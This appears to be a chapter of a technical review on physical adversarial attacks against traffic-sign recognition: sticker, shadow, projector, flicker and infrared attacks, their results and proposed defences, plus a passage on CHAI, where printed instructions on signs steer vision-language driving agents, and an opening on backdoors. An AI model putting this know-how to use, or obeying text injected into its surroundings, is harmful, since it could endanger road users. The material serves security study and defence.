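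A more refined attack worked less well when printed. It altered each image in many small steps towards the label that the classifier rated least likely. The classifier correctly labelled only 1% of the resulting digital images, but 60% of the printed ones, compared with 71% of unaltered prints. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that a long search tunes the pixels to one another so finely that small errors in printing and photography break the pattern. Selecting only images on which the attack had succeeded with high confidence made matters worse, raising the destruction rate from 72.2% to 87.5%. An attacker who chooses the pattern that works best on digital images may therefore choose one that fails when printed.

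To see which disturbances made the attacks fail, they also applied them one at a time by computer. Changes in brightness and contrast undid fewer than 5% of the fast method's successes and fewer than 20% of those of the least-likely-label attack. Blur, noise and JPEG compression had a much larger effect, and could undo 80% to 90% of the successes of the many-step attacks.

The researchers worked indoors and pointed the camera roughly straight at the page, which made the attack easier. A road sign is a harder target because its image grows from a few pixels to hundreds as the car approaches, and at long range the camera averages away any detail finer than a pixel. The pattern also looks narrower from the side, and sunlight changes its colours. Printers can't reproduce every colour a screen can show. Digital attacks tend to change the whole image, but an attacker at the roadside can't change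 the sign's background.

### How RP2 designs a sticker

RP2, short for Robust Physical Perturbations, deals with most of these problems inside the search itself. In the notation used earlier for the sticker search, Eykholt and colleagues look for

$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\delta}\; \lambda\,\|M_x \cdot \delta\|_p \;+\; \mathrm{NPS} \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{x_i \sim X^V}\, L\big(F_\Theta(x_i + T_i(M_x \cdot \delta)),\, y^*\big)$$

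The mask $M_x$ is a grid with ones where the sticker goes and zeros everywhere else. Multiplying by it removes every change outside the sticker, so the search can't alter the background. The researchers can give the mask any outline, which lets them disguise the sticker. They shaped one mask like the graffiti words "LOVE" and "HATE".

The first term penalises the size of the change, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily. A large $\lambda$ gives a fainter pattern with less effect on the classifier.

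NPS, the non-printability score, comes from earlier work on glasses that fool face recognition. If $R$ is the set of colours in the sticker and $P$ the set of colours that the printer can produce, then

$$\mathrm{NPS} = \sum_{\hat p \in R}\; \prod_{p' \in P} |\hat p - p'|$$

If a colour matches a printable one, one factor of its product is zero, so it adds no penalty. The penalty is large for colours far from any the printer can produce, so the search moves away from them.

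The last term measures how well the attack works, averaged over many views. $X^V$ contains photographs of a real stop sign from different distances and angles and in different light, along with versions that a program has cropped, brightened or distorted. The function $T_i$ fits the sticker to the sign in each photograph, so a tilted sign gets a tilted sticker. A pattern that works from only one position does badly on this average. Eykholt and colleagues included real photographs because they expected simulated views alone to miss physical effects.

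The researchers run the search twice. In the first pass, the mask covers the whole sign and $p = 1$. This penalty adds up the absolute sizes of the changes, which favours changing only the few pixels where a change has the most effect. The researchers then put sticker-shaped masks where the changes cluster. In the second pass, they search inside those masks with $p = 2$, which penalises a few extreme values more than many moderate ones. Then they print the result, cut it out and stick it on the sign.

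### Results on two classifiers

Eykholt and colleagues first photographed each altered stop sign from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away and up to 60 degrees off-centre. Then they mounted a phone in a car, started filming about 250 feet from the sign, drove towards it on a straight road at up to 20 mph, and classified every tenth frame. The target label was Speed Limit 45 for the model trained on LISA and Speed Limit 80 for the one trained on GTSRB.

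| Model | Alteration | Read as target, 15 positions | Read as target, drive-by frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| LISA | Poster over the whole sign | 100% | 100% |
| LISA | Graffiti stickers | 66.7% | not tested |
| LISA | Black and white art stickers | 100% | 84.8% |
| GTSRB | Black and white art stickers | 80% | 87.5% |

The LISA model had classified the clean sign correctly from every position and in every sampled frame, so the alterations caused the errors. But each row describes only one pattern on one sign. If the 15 positions were random draws, a perfect score would still be compatible with a true success rate of about 82%.

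With the art stickers, the LISA model's score for Speed Limit 45 ranged from 37% to 79% and was below 50% at four of the 15 positions. A system that ignored labels with a score under 50% would have reported no speed limit at those four positions, but it would also have missed the stop sign. The graffiti stickers failed at four of the five positions 5 feet away and at one position 10 feet away, but worked at all seven positions 15 feet or more away. A car would therefore be most likely to label the sign correctly when it had almost reached it.

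The GTSRB model was more confident and less predictable. From 20 feet away and 15 degrees off-centre, it classified the sign as Speed Limit 80 with a score of 97%. From 15 feet at the same angle, it classified it as a stop sign with a score of 90%. Averaging over views made the pattern work from most positions, but it still failed at some positions in between.

Eykholt and colleagues also altered only the arrow on a right-turn sign, with a large $\lambda$ to keep the change faint. The LISA model classified it as a stop sign from 11 of the 15 positions, often by a small margin. At one position, "Stop" and "Yield" both scored 13%.

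All of these attacks were white-box. Eykholt and colleagues argue that an attacker could approximate a car's model by reverse engineering, but they left black-box tests to others. They also trained both road-sign models themselves. To test RP2 on a standard model, Inception v3, they put a single sticker on a microwave oven, which the model labelled a phone from nine of ten positions.

Cropping is the most important limit of these experiments. The researchers cropped every photograph by hand to match the images they had given to RP2. When they used loose random crops that still contained most of the sign, the art stickers' targeted success fell to 70% on the LISA model and 60% on the GTSRB model. The attacker therefore had less control over which label appeared, but the models still mislabeled 90% and 100% of the crops, respectively. Even the loose crops came from someone who knew where the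 sign was, whereas a car has to find it.

### Can a sticker fool a detector?

Four researchers at the University of Illinois thought that a detector would be much harder to fool. *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, July 2017) reported that distance made the attacks available at the time ineffective. The researchers photographed stop signs from a car window, computed alterations against the YOLO detector, printed the cropped signs on A4 paper and photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. The small prints stood in for full-size signs a few metres away.

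At 0.5 metres, YOLO detected 65% of the clean prints and 29% of those altered with a many-step attack. At 1.5 metres, it detected 28% of the clean prints and 27% of the altered ones. The researchers also attached printed signs to a larger, real stop sign and drove towards it with a webcam on the windscreen. YOLO misclassified one altered sign as a sports ball in two frames, but its results for altered and clean prints were otherwise similar.

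The experiment supports a narrower conclusion than the paper's title suggests. Lu and colleagues computed each alteration for a single photograph, without averaging over views as RP2 does, so there was little reason to expect it to work at other distances. YOLO also performed poorly on clean prints at 1.5 metres, which left little room for an attack to make it worse. One set of coarser patterns, computed against a classifier, became more effective with distance. YOLO found signs with these patterns 70% as often as clean ones at 0.5 metres, but only 23% as often at 1.5 metres.

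RP2 appeared the same month and seemed to answer them. In October the Illinois group ran two ready-made detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on RP2's own photographs and videos. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017) reports that both detectors found the altered signs about as well as real ones. The group thought the result was too obvious to need a significance test.

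They offered several reasons. A flat sign that is cropped tightly and resized to a standard square looks nearly the same from any distance or angle, so the cropping accounted for much of the success credited to RP2. A detector draws its own boxes imprecisely, so the pattern's position within the box varies. It also processes the sign's surroundings, and at higher resolution. RP2's classifiers received 32 by 32 pixels, while each of YOLO's predictions uses at least 64 by 64.

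The argument about cropping is a good one, and the later drop to 70% and 60% with random crops partly supports it. The experiment is less decisive because Eykholt and colleagues had designed their stickers for two small classifiers. To fool YOLO and Faster R-CNN, the stickers had to transfer to another model and also work on a detector. Their failure doesn't show what a sticker designed for a detector could do. Lu and colleagues claimed only that nobody had yet produced a physical example that fooled a detector.

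Two months later, three of them produced one. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) filmed approaches to stop signs, marked the sign's eight corners by hand in each selected frame, and searched for one pattern that lowered Faster R-CNN's average stop-sign score across the frames. They then pasted three such patterns into 260 frames, including some used in the search. Faster R-CNN had found the unaltered sign in all 260 frames but found the altered sign in only 12.

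Printing the patterns removed most of this effect. Two of them made little difference on a real sign. The third was so extreme that it no longer looked much like ordinary wear, and Faster R-CNN found the sign carrying it in 78 of 209 frames, compared with 151 of 205 for a smaller clean sign. Even this pattern failed at the closest range, where hiding the sign would matter most. With open sky behind the sign, Faster R-CNN found it at that range in 48 of 51 frames, slightly more often than the clean one. Patterns confined to a sticker-sized area occasionally hid distant signs but never near ones. Lu and colleagues concluded that a detector's search for bounding boxes acts as a natural defence.

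### Redesigning RP2 for detectors

The RP2 researchers announced their own attack on YOLO the same month, in *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* (2017). In July 2018, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues published the full account, *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, which described three changes to the algorithm.

The first concerns the loss. A classifier produces one list of scores, but YOLO v2 divides the image into 361 cells and makes five predictions in each, so a hiding attack has to suppress the stop sign in 1,805 boxes at once. If $P(s, b, x)$ is the stop-sign probability in box $b$ of cell $s$, the new loss is the largest of them:

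$$J(x) = \max_{s,\,b}\; P(s, b, x)$$

Pushing the maximum below YOLO's detection threshold pushes every other box below it too.

In early trials the pattern stopped working when the sign moved to another part of the image. The second change was therefore to place and rotate the sign at random in each round of the search. These random variations replaced the real photographs from many angles that Eykholt and colleagues had favoured a year earlier, because lining up the sticker with the sign in such photographs took too much work.

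Finally, they replaced the size penalty with total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels. The size penalty gave speckled patterns that blurred away at a distance, while total variation favours smooth patches that a camera can still make out.

Eykholt and colleagues tested a full-size poster and a pair of rectangular stickers placed above and below the word on a real stop sign. They began filming 30 feet away and stopped when the sign was out of the picture. They then ran the same videos through Faster R-CNN, which they had not used to design the poster or stickers. The table gives the share of frames in which each detector missed the sign.

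| Test | YOLO v2 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Poster, indoors | 85.6% | 85.9% |
| Stickers, indoors | 85.0% | 58.9% |
| Poster, outdoors | 72.5% | 40.2% |
| Stickers, outdoors | 63.5% | 18.9% |

The YOLO column refutes the strongest reading of the Illinois results, since two stickers hid a real sign outdoors in most frames. The Faster R-CNN column partly supports the Illinois group, because stickers designed for one detector did poorly on another once the test moved outdoors. The true figures may be even lower, because these are shares of all frames and the researchers did not correct for misses on a clean sign, although they had done so in their classifier experiments. Faster R-CNN also reported an object only when its score reached 80%, and a threshold that high makes signs easier to hide.

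The effect of a 63.5% miss rate would depend on how the car combines frames. Eykholt and colleagues expected cars to use a majority vote, and this attack would succeed against one. But the stickers worked least well when the sign was partly out of the picture, and YOLO detected it very often then. A car that needs to detect the sign in only one frame would do so at that point, though possibly too late. At 30 mph, a car covers the last 30 feet in about 0.7 seconds, so it would have to detect the sign well before these videos begin to be able to stop.

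The same researchers tried an appearing attack, placing stickers on an office wall and a cupboard to make YOLO detect stop signs that weren't there. From within 10 feet, it did so in 25% to 79% of frames, depending on the video. The researchers call these results preliminary.

*ShapeShifter* (2018) attacked Faster R-CNN directly, with posters that replaced the whole face of the sign. Its designers thought a person would probably notice the changes but still recognise a stop sign. *Seeing isn't Believing* (2018) reports hiding and appearing attacks on YOLO v3 and Faster R-CNN with success rates of up to 92.4%, at distances from 1 to 25 metres and angles of up to 60 degrees on either side. Its appearing attack nests two patterns, one for long range and one for short, so no single pattern has to work at every scale. The 92.4% is the best result, so it is a poor estimate of the usual success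 rate.

All of these experiments used a handful of signs. REAP, a benchmark by Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022), tests patches on more than 14,000 road signs in real street photographs. The benchmark stores each sign's position and lighting so that a program can add a patch at the right angle and brightness. Patches did less damage under these conditions than earlier work had suggested, and success in a simpler simulation didn't predict success in the realistic one. REAP is digital, so it doesn't test the effects of printing a patch or filming it with a moving camera. But its sample is large enough that an unlucky choice of signs can't explain the lower success rates.

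Both sides of the dispute were therefore partly right. A printed pattern can make an untampered detector miss a real sign, but the pattern usually has to be large, and it works best on the detector its designer had access to.

### Why not just cover the sign?

Another objection is that attackers have little reason to use the stickers, even if they work. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) points out that RP2 takes a lot of effort and expertise, while an attacker could put a bag over the stop sign, cover it with a picture of another sign or knock it over. Signs also blow down in storms, and pedestrians wear shirts with road signs printed on them. A self-driving car has to be safe when a stop sign is missing, and a car that can do this would also cope with a hidden one.

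This is a strong argument against treating a hiding attack as a new kind of danger, but it is weaker for an attack that changes the sign's label. A car whose map shows a stop sign might slow down when it detects none, but if it reads the sign as Speed Limit 45, it has false information rather than missing information. Covering the sign with a printed speed limit would have the same effect, but every driver would see the wrong sign and somebody would probably report it. The practical case for a computed sticker therefore depends on people still seeing an ordinary, slightly scruffy stop sign. There is little evidence that they would. RP2's designers reasoned that people ignore graffiti, while *ShapeShifter* expected people to notice its posters.

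### Plainer and less visible stickers

Recent studies have tried to make stickers simpler or harder to spot. In *Adversarial Universal Stickers*, Etim and Szefer use a plain black or white rectangle instead of a computed pattern. They search only for the rectangle's size and one position that works on every sign.

The researchers took Street View images of a stop sign, a yield sign and a merge sign and found the area shared by all three faces. They tried the rectangle at every position within that area and kept the position where LISA-CNN gave wrong labels the highest average score. This method requires the model's scores but not its weights. The best black rectangle measured 40% by 50% of the sign's dimensions and made LISA-CNN label all three signs as pedestrian crossings, with scores between 65% and 88%. The best single white rectangle made the model mislabel the stop and merge signs but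 not the yield sign.

Etim and Szefer chose the sticker's position on the same three images that they used to measure success, so their experiment is too limited to support their claim that the sticker would work on any street sign. They also pasted the stickers in digitally and tested only one small model. Scores for the wrong label rose as the black rectangle grew, which suggests that some of the effect comes simply from covering the sign.

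The predicted labels are more useful for a comparison with backdoors. The stickers nearly always produced the label "pedestrian crossing", whatever the sign or sticker colour, and Etim and Szefer don't know why. An attacker who wanted a sign classified as a speed limit would have needed another method. RP2 can target a chosen label because it computes a pattern for one sign. The universal rectangle is simpler but doesn't give the attacker that control.

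In *The Outline of Deception*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025) try to make the patch less noticeable. Drivers look at the number or symbol in the middle of a sign, so the patch is a thin ring around the edge. A segmentation program traces the sign's outline, and a neural network fills the ring with a pattern that matches the sign's colour and texture. The ring is 4% as wide as the image and covers less than 10% of its pixels on average.

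The researchers trained four classifiers on Chinese road signs and attacked each with full access to its weights. At best, the digital attack succeeded on 80% of images for ResNet50, 84% for GTSRB-CNN, 89% for ResNet18 and 92% for MobileNet. Any wrong label counted as success. The attack only lowers the correct label's score, which they say gives the search more freedom.

For the physical test, Ji and colleagues printed altered signs on A4 paper and photographed them with a phone in daylight, from 0.5 to 1.5 metres away and up to 15 degrees off-centre. They cropped the photographs before classifying them. GTSRB-CNN, the model they had designed these patches for, misread 78.3%, and the other three models misread between 43.3% and 51.7%. All four had read every clean print correctly. The researchers had chosen the patches that transferred best in the digital tests, so an attacker without that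 knowledge should expect a lower success rate. Success also fell as distance increased within the tested range.

A ring that thin would probably attract less attention than two black bars. Ji and colleagues measured stealth with formulas that compare two images for similarity, which can't show whether a driver would notice the ring. The physical part of this study used paper prints, a phone held close and a controlled crop, much the same design as when Kurakin and colleagues photographed their office printouts nine years earlier.

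### Attacking a model the designer can't inspect

An attacker who can't inspect a car's model can query it, or design a sticker on another model and hope it transfers. GRAPHITE, by Feng, Mangaokar and colleagues (2022), takes the first approach and uses only the label the model returns, without scores or weights. It chooses the sticker's shape and position automatically, whereas RP2 needed a person to look at the first pass and place the masks. On a GTSRB classifier, it found an attack for all 1,806 possible pairs of true and target labels. The stickers covered about 17% of the image on average and produced the target label in about 78% of simulated views.

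GRAPHITE achieves targeted attacks without inside knowledge of the model, a problem RP2 had left open. It needed an average of 126,000 queries per pair. An attacker can easily make that many queries to a model on a server, but it would be impractical to make them by driving past a sign and reading the dashboard each time.

Transfer attacks need no queries, and researchers have most recently tried to make them more reliable by designing one patch against several models. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) optimise a patch against YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN together. During the search, they adjust the weight of each detector so that the patch doesn't specialise in one, and they blank out random parts of the patch to spread its effect over the whole area.

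They report mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that measures how well a detector finds, labels and boxes objects. They did not use a third detector, SSD, to design the patch, so its scores test whether the attack transfers. SSD scored 56.9 with plain grey patches pasted onto the objects in a standard photograph collection, 37.5 with the best of the earlier attacks they compared, and 32.1 with the optimised patch. For YOLOv5, which they did use in the design, the optimised patch lowered the score from 58.9 to 23.6.

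The unseen detector thus lost 25 points to the patch, and YOLOv5 lost 35. That gap is much smaller than the one between YOLO v2 and Faster R-CNN in the 2018 outdoor sticker test, but the two experiments are hard to compare. Zhu and colleagues attacked objects in general, mostly people and vehicles, with a square patch in the middle of each, and measured the effect digitally. They also photographed printed patches in real scenes, but give example pictures without a success rate. They designed the patch to degrade detection as a whole, so an attacker couldn't learn from the result how to make an unknown model read a stop sign as a chosen speed limit.

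## Experiments with light, infrared and printed words

A sticker stays on the sign after the attacker leaves, and every passing car films the same pattern. In *SLAP*, Lovisotto, Turner and colleagues (2020) call stickers obvious and semi-permanent, and point out that an attacker can't modify one after putting it up. A beam of light avoids some of these problems because the attacker can switch it on for one car and off for the next without touching the sign, but it has to compete with daylight.

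### Shadows

In the simplest of these attacks, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022) used a piece of cardboard to cast a triangular shadow on a speed limit sign (*Shadows can be Dangerous*). They modelled a shadow by multiplying each shaded pixel's lightness $L$ by a factor $k$ and leaving its colour unchanged. In a public collection of shadow photographs, $k$ averaged 0.43.

The attacker chooses only where the triangle's three corners go. A program tries many triangles at once and moves each towards the best positions found so far, until the label changes. The program needs the classifier's scores but not its weights. With $k$ at 0.43, simulated shadows fooled LISA-CNN on 98% of test images after an average of about 91 queries, and GTSRB-CNN on 90% after about 127. Paler shadows worked less well, with success rates of 73% and 67% at a $k$ of 0.7.

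For the outdoor test, Zhong and colleagues filmed a Speed Limit 25 sign while moving towards it, and drew the box around the sign by hand in each of 220 frames. The classifier misread every frame, 96% of them as Speed Limit 35, so a majority vote over frames would also have returned 35. The researchers didn't choose that label themselves, because their search takes whichever wrong label is easiest to produce and then looks for a triangular shadow that strengthens it. They couldn't target a label directly, probably because a shadow can change an image in only a few ways. When they repeated the test in a dark stairwell with a torch, the classifier mostly read a Speed Limit 45 sign as "Signal Ahead".

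A fixed piece of cardboard casts a moving shadow, so the attack can work at one time of day but not at others. Zhong and colleagues simulated this for eight German speed limit signs, targeting 8:30 a.m. The classifier identified one 30 km/h sign correctly until 8:28, then misclassified it as 80 km/h for two minutes and as 20 km/h for another 45 seconds before identifying it correctly again. Across the eight signs, the errors lasted from dozens of seconds to several minutes. The simulation assumes steady sunshine, and the attack in general needs one strong light source. *Time Traveling to Defend Against Adversarial Example Attacks in Image Classification* (2024) extended the simulated attack to Street View images of real signs.

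Retraining the classifiers on images with random shadows lowered the attack's success rate from 98% to 59% on LISA-CNN and from 90% to 74% on GTSRB-CNN, and reduced clean accuracy by less than 0.1 points. Training on random noise had done little against patterns matched to a model's weights. Random shadows may help more because six coordinates define a triangle, so a random triangle is more likely to be close to the most damaging one.

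### Projectors and flickering lamps

Lovisotto and colleagues projected a computed pattern onto stop signs to attack both detectors and classifiers. The pattern can cover the whole sign, and it got past SentiNet, a program designed to detect physical attacks such as stickers. Retraining the model on such attacks reduced their effectiveness by up to 80%.

A projector can only add light. If ambient light reaches a sign with intensity $A$ and the projector adds $P$, the parts it lights are brighter than the rest by a factor of $1 + P/A$. A beam that doubles the sign's brightness at dusk adds only 1% when the ambient light is a hundred times stronger. Drivers can see the projected pattern whenever the camera can.

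A flickering lamp hides the pattern from people by exploiting how most digital cameras take a picture. The sensor exposes its rows one after another, from top to bottom, which engineers call a rolling shutter. Sayles, Hooda and colleagues (2020), in *Invisible Perturbations*, describe how a lamp whose brightness changes during the exposure leaves horizontal stripes across the image. If the lamp's brightness over time is $f(t)$, row $v$ records its average over that row's own exposure:

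$$g(v) = \frac{1}{t_{exp}} \int_{v t_{ro}}^{v t_{ro} + t_{exp}} f(t)\, dt$$

Here $t_{ro}$ is the delay between neighbouring rows and $t_{exp}$ is the exposure time. A person sees steady light because the flicker is too fast for the eye. The attacker computes $f(t)$ much as they would compute a sticker, except that the pattern can vary only from row to row.

Stripes that fool the classifier in one frame may fail in the next. They roll up or down the image unless the light's flicker matches the camera's frame rate, and the sign moves and grows in the image as the car approaches. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles*, handled both problems by matching the flicker to the frame rate and tracking the car. The classifier then gave the same wrong label in up to 94% of frames as the car passed. The attacker still couldn't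 choose the label, because the stripes stayed at a fixed but unknown height in the image. Controlling the height requires knowing when each frame begins, so the researchers attached a sensor to the camera's power wire. They then got the label they chose in up to 97% of attempts. Both results come from an outdoor test track, with a camera model used in the reference design for Baidu's self-driving software.

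The targeted version requires a sensor on the car, which Guo and colleagues suggest a colluding mechanic could fit during maintenance. The attacker therefore needs access to the car before the attack, much as someone planting a backdoor needs access to the model, and loses one of the main advantages of evasion.

### Light that only the camera records

Image sensors respond to some infrared light, which people can't see. Most cameras have a filter that blocks it, but some carmakers leave the filter out so that the camera works better at night. *Invisible Reflections* (Sato, Bhupathiraju and colleagues, 2024) explains why infrared then appears in the image as a false colour, usually purple, magenta or orange. Each point on the sensor sits behind a red, green or blue filter, but some infrared leaks through all three, and the sensor records it as visible light.

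An infrared attack therefore works only if the sensor records light that the driver can't see and the model misreads the resulting image. Sato and colleagues tested the second condition by aiming an infrared laser at random parts of a stop sign. Three of four models made no mistakes, and the fourth made mistakes in 20% of trials. When a program chose the spot's position, size and brightness, all four failed every time. In the speed limit tests, a detector trained on the Mapillary collection of street images also failed in every trial with the optimised spot. That result is less impressive, because the detector was poor to begin with and failed in every trial with a random spot too.

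A laser beam spreads very little, so the attack worked from up to 25 metres away indoors, but it was more sensitive to lighting. A spot designed at 100 lux (the unit for light falling on a surface) fooled a stop-sign classifier up to about 230 lux but mostly failed above that. On a speed limit sign, it worked at every level up to 300 lux. Sato and colleagues attribute the difference to the spot standing out better on white than on red. They redesigned the spot to work outdoors at 982 lux, with the laser closer to the sign. They expect the attack to fail in direct sunlight, which delivers tens of thousands of lux, unless the laser is dangerously powerful.

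The researchers also drove towards the signs from 12 metres away at 5 to 13 km/h. Counting any wrong label as a misreading, classifiers misread the stop sign in 85% to 100% of frames at night and 80% to 100% by day, and the speed limit sign in at least 99% of frames. The simulation often predicted the wrong label, and for the speed limit sign at night it was right in at most 31% of frames. Some detectors were harder to fool than the classifiers. A spot designed for YOLOv3 at 6 metres worked in every trial at that distance and in none at 4, 5 or 7 metres.

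An infrared filter would block the laser light, but the camera would see less well at night. Sato and colleagues instead propose checking for speckle, the fine grain that laser light produces on a rough surface. Their program finds regions with a suspicious false colour and tests whether the brightness there changes sharply from pixel to pixel. It detected 96% of attacks by day and 92% at night, with false alarms on 2.7% and 6.7% of ordinary images. At night, that is about one false alarm for every 15 ordinary images, which would be a nuisance in a car that films signs continuously.

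### Choosing the label with an infrared torch

Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025), in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, replaced the laser with an infrared torch and a transparent film, and could choose which wrong label the attack produced. They presented the work at the NDSS security conference in February 2026. They argue that many modern cars are exposed. They say that the Tesla Model 3, for example, has no infrared filters, and that systems from Mobileye, Mercedes and others stay sensitive to infrared.

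The device works like a slide projector. Small printed squares on the film block the torch, so the sign receives infrared everywhere except in those squares. The researchers measured how the torch changes each colour channel $c$ of the image:

$$\mathrm{IR}_c = \mathrm{VIS}_c + \rho_c\, \mathrm{VIS}_r$$

$\mathrm{VIS}_c$ is the channel's value without the torch, $\mathrm{VIS}_r$ is the red channel's value, and $\rho_c$ decreases as ambient light increases. Under this formula, white and red surfaces change a lot while black digits stay black.

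A program starts with squares in random places, moves some of them, and keeps the change if it lowers

$$\max_{i \neq t} f_i(x) - f_t(x)$$

where $f_i$ is the score for label $i$ and $t$ is the label the attacker wants. Once the result is negative, the target has the highest score. Many squares give the search far more freedom than a single triangle or laser spot, which is why it can aim for a particular label. It uses the model's scores but not its weights.

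In simulation, the hardest task was to make a stop sign look like a chosen speed limit. On GTSRB images, this worked 76% of the time in near darkness, 69% at 2,000 lux and no more than 15% at 5,000 lux. Changing one speed limit into the lowest one was easier, with success rates of 96%, 92% and no more than 41% at the same light levels.

The physical tests took place at about 1,000 lux. The researchers made ten patterns for each kind of error and pointed a camera without an infrared filter at the sign. Indoors, from the standard position, all the patterns worked. In the table of outdoor results, the parked figures are shares of patterns, and the driving figures are shares of frames on an approach from 30 metres.

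| Intended error | Parked | 10 km/h | 30 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit read as a chosen lower one | 90% | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| Speed limit read as a chosen higher one | 80% | 93.7% | 90.0% |
| Stop sign read as a chosen speed limit | 100% | 96.3% | 84.5% |
| Sign given any wrong label | 100% | 84.8% | 84.4% |
| Sign not detected | 100% | 79.8% | 85.7% |

In the driving tests, attacks aimed at a chosen error succeeded more often than attacks aimed at any error, even though the second kind should be easier because every targeted success is also an error. Differences of about 10 points between rows therefore probably come from the particular patterns, signs and drives. Still, a hidden, inexpensive lamp produced chosen errors in most frames from a moving car. In a separate test with the camera parked 4 to 9 metres ahead of the sign, success averaged more than 90% at almost every position,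 and headlights made no significant difference.

The researchers also argue that an attacker doesn't need access to the victim's classifier, because patterns designed on one classifier can fool another. In digital tests between different types of classifier, this worked in 56% to 77% of cases, counting any wrong label as a success. Getting the second classifier to give a label the attacker has chosen is harder, because it has to make the same mistake as the first. These tests don't measure how often that happens.

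Their proposed defence uses a segmentation program to count the shapes in an image and rejects the image if there are too many, because a sign covered in squares contains many more distinct shapes than an ordinary sign. On images from a parked camera, 2% of attacks got through, and the F1-score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms, was 99%. From a moving car, 25% got through and the F1-score fell to 85%, probably because distant signs are too small to segment well. The researchers set the thresholds using the same images on which they report these results, which tends to overstate a detector's accuracy. An attacker who knew about the check could also search for patterns with fewer, larger shapes.

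### A spinning infrared display

The newest of these attacks, from June 2026, gives up control of the label in return for a pattern that the attacker can change remotely. Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026), in *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, put a spinning arm of infrared lights in front of a sign. The arm turns too fast to see, so a person sees the sign through it, while a camera with a long enough exposure records a glowing disc. If the arm turns $f_{rot}$ times a second, the camera captures the whole disc only when

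$$t_{exp} \geq \frac{1}{f_{rot}}$$

Cameras use much shorter exposures in bright daylight, so the researchers tested the display indoors and at night.

They filmed a stop sign and a German 30 km/h sign, each from 5, 10, 15 and 20 metres. They had chosen the disc's position by simulating it at every point of a grid over the sign and taking the one that caused the most errors. The table shows the share of frames with a 30-centimetre disc that two classifiers trained on GTSRB misread.

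| Sign and classifier | Light | 5 m | 10 m | 15 m | 20 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop, ResNet-50 | indoor | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Stop, ResNet-50 | night | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Stop, ConvNeXt small | indoor | 41% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Stop, ConvNeXt small | night | 73% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 30 km/h, ResNet-50 | indoor | 3% | 77% | 100% | 56% |
| 30 km/h, ResNet-50 | night | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
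| 30 km/h, ConvNeXt small | indoor | 4% | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| 30 km/h, ConvNeXt small | night | 88% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With the lights off and the arm still spinning, both classifiers read all of these frames correctly, so the arm wasn't causing the errors. When the researchers moved the disc to the "S" of the stop sign, ResNet-50 misread only 1% of frames at 5 metres and 5% at 10 metres, but still misread all of them at 20 metres.

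They then tested ten other models on the well-placed footage, making twelve in all. On the stop sign, the full disc almost never worked at 5 metres but fooled most of the models at 15 and 20 metres. The two exceptions were Faster R-CNN, which found the stop sign behind the full disc in every frame at every distance, and a larger ConvNeXt model trained on GTSRB, which misread only 13% of frames at 20 metres and almost none at shorter distances. A car that needs just one correct frame would often recognise the sign at close range, though perhaps too late to stop.

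The most common wrong label for both signs was "No Vehicles", which in Germany is an empty white disc with a red border. A bright disc on a red-edged sign looks similar, so the display may work partly by imitating a real sign. It doesn't let the attacker choose the label.

For the driving test, Kühr and colleagues attached a 15-centimetre version to the 30 km/h sign in an indoor car park and drove towards it from 30 metres away at up to 10 km/h. Five of the seven classifiers misread between 59% and 98% of frames. ResNet-50 misread between 28% and 64% over five nearly identical drives, so a single drive would not have measured the attack's strength reliably.

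The attack misled both classifiers in every frame, but adding an infrared filter to the same sensor stopped it completely. For cars without a filter, the researchers propose a software check based on colour. Their sensor records infrared as magenta, so the edge of an overexposed spot contains more very bright red and blue pixels than green ones. The check caught between 55% and 99% of attacked images, depending on the test, and raised two false alarms in about 27,000 ordinary images. It relies on the colour response of one sensor, so a carmaker would have to adapt it to each camera.

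Blocking infrared does not fix the weakness in the model itself. When the researchers built a display with visible colours, its blue, cyan and magenta discs, which a driver could see, made a classifier misread the stop sign in every frame at all four distances.

Kühr and colleagues call their display "triggered" because the attacker can switch it on for a particular car. In that respect it resembles a backdoor, but nobody has tampered with the model. An attacker who tampers with training can turn a light pattern such as a laser spot into a true backdoor trigger.

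### Words on a sign

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text. Developers hope that such models will handle situations missing from a driving system's training data, because they can apply common sense to images. The models can also read words that appear in those images, so an attacker can place written text where a vehicle's camera will capture it.

In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) placed misleading instructions in a model's view, for example on a sign, to steer what it did next. This is a form of prompt injection, in which a model treats text from its surroundings as a command from its user. The researchers searched systematically through possible wordings, built a dictionary of promising ones, and used a second model to turn them into signs. They tested the method on agents for driving, emergency drone landing and tracking objects from the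 air, and on a real robotic vehicle.

A computed sticker makes a classifier misread a sign, whereas a printed instruction works only if the model reads it correctly and then follows it. A model that reads better could therefore be easier to attack this way. Training a model to ignore small pixel changes wouldn't help, and Burbano and colleagues call for defences that go beyond this kind of robustness.

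Words also differ from a backdoor's trigger because the model learns the meaning of a phrase like "turn left" in ordinary training. It associates a yellow square with "speed limit" only if someone has trained it to do so. An attacker can therefore use words to prompt a particular action without tampering with the model or knowing its weights. The method is closer to ordinary evasion in that some phrases work better than others, and the attacker has to search for them.

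A driving model can't ignore all text in the scene, because it has to follow road signs. It must obey "STOP" on a red octagon but disregard the same word on an advertisement. People can also read the attacker's sign, so this attack lacks the invisibility that the infrared researchers sought. Even so, a driver may see an odd sign and not realise that the car is following it.

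## Experiments that plant backdoors in sign recognisers

An attacker who takes part in a model's training can plant a weakness, whereas the designers of stickers and light patterns have to search for one. Experiments with planted backdoors measure how reliably a chosen trigger works and how much access the attacker needs.

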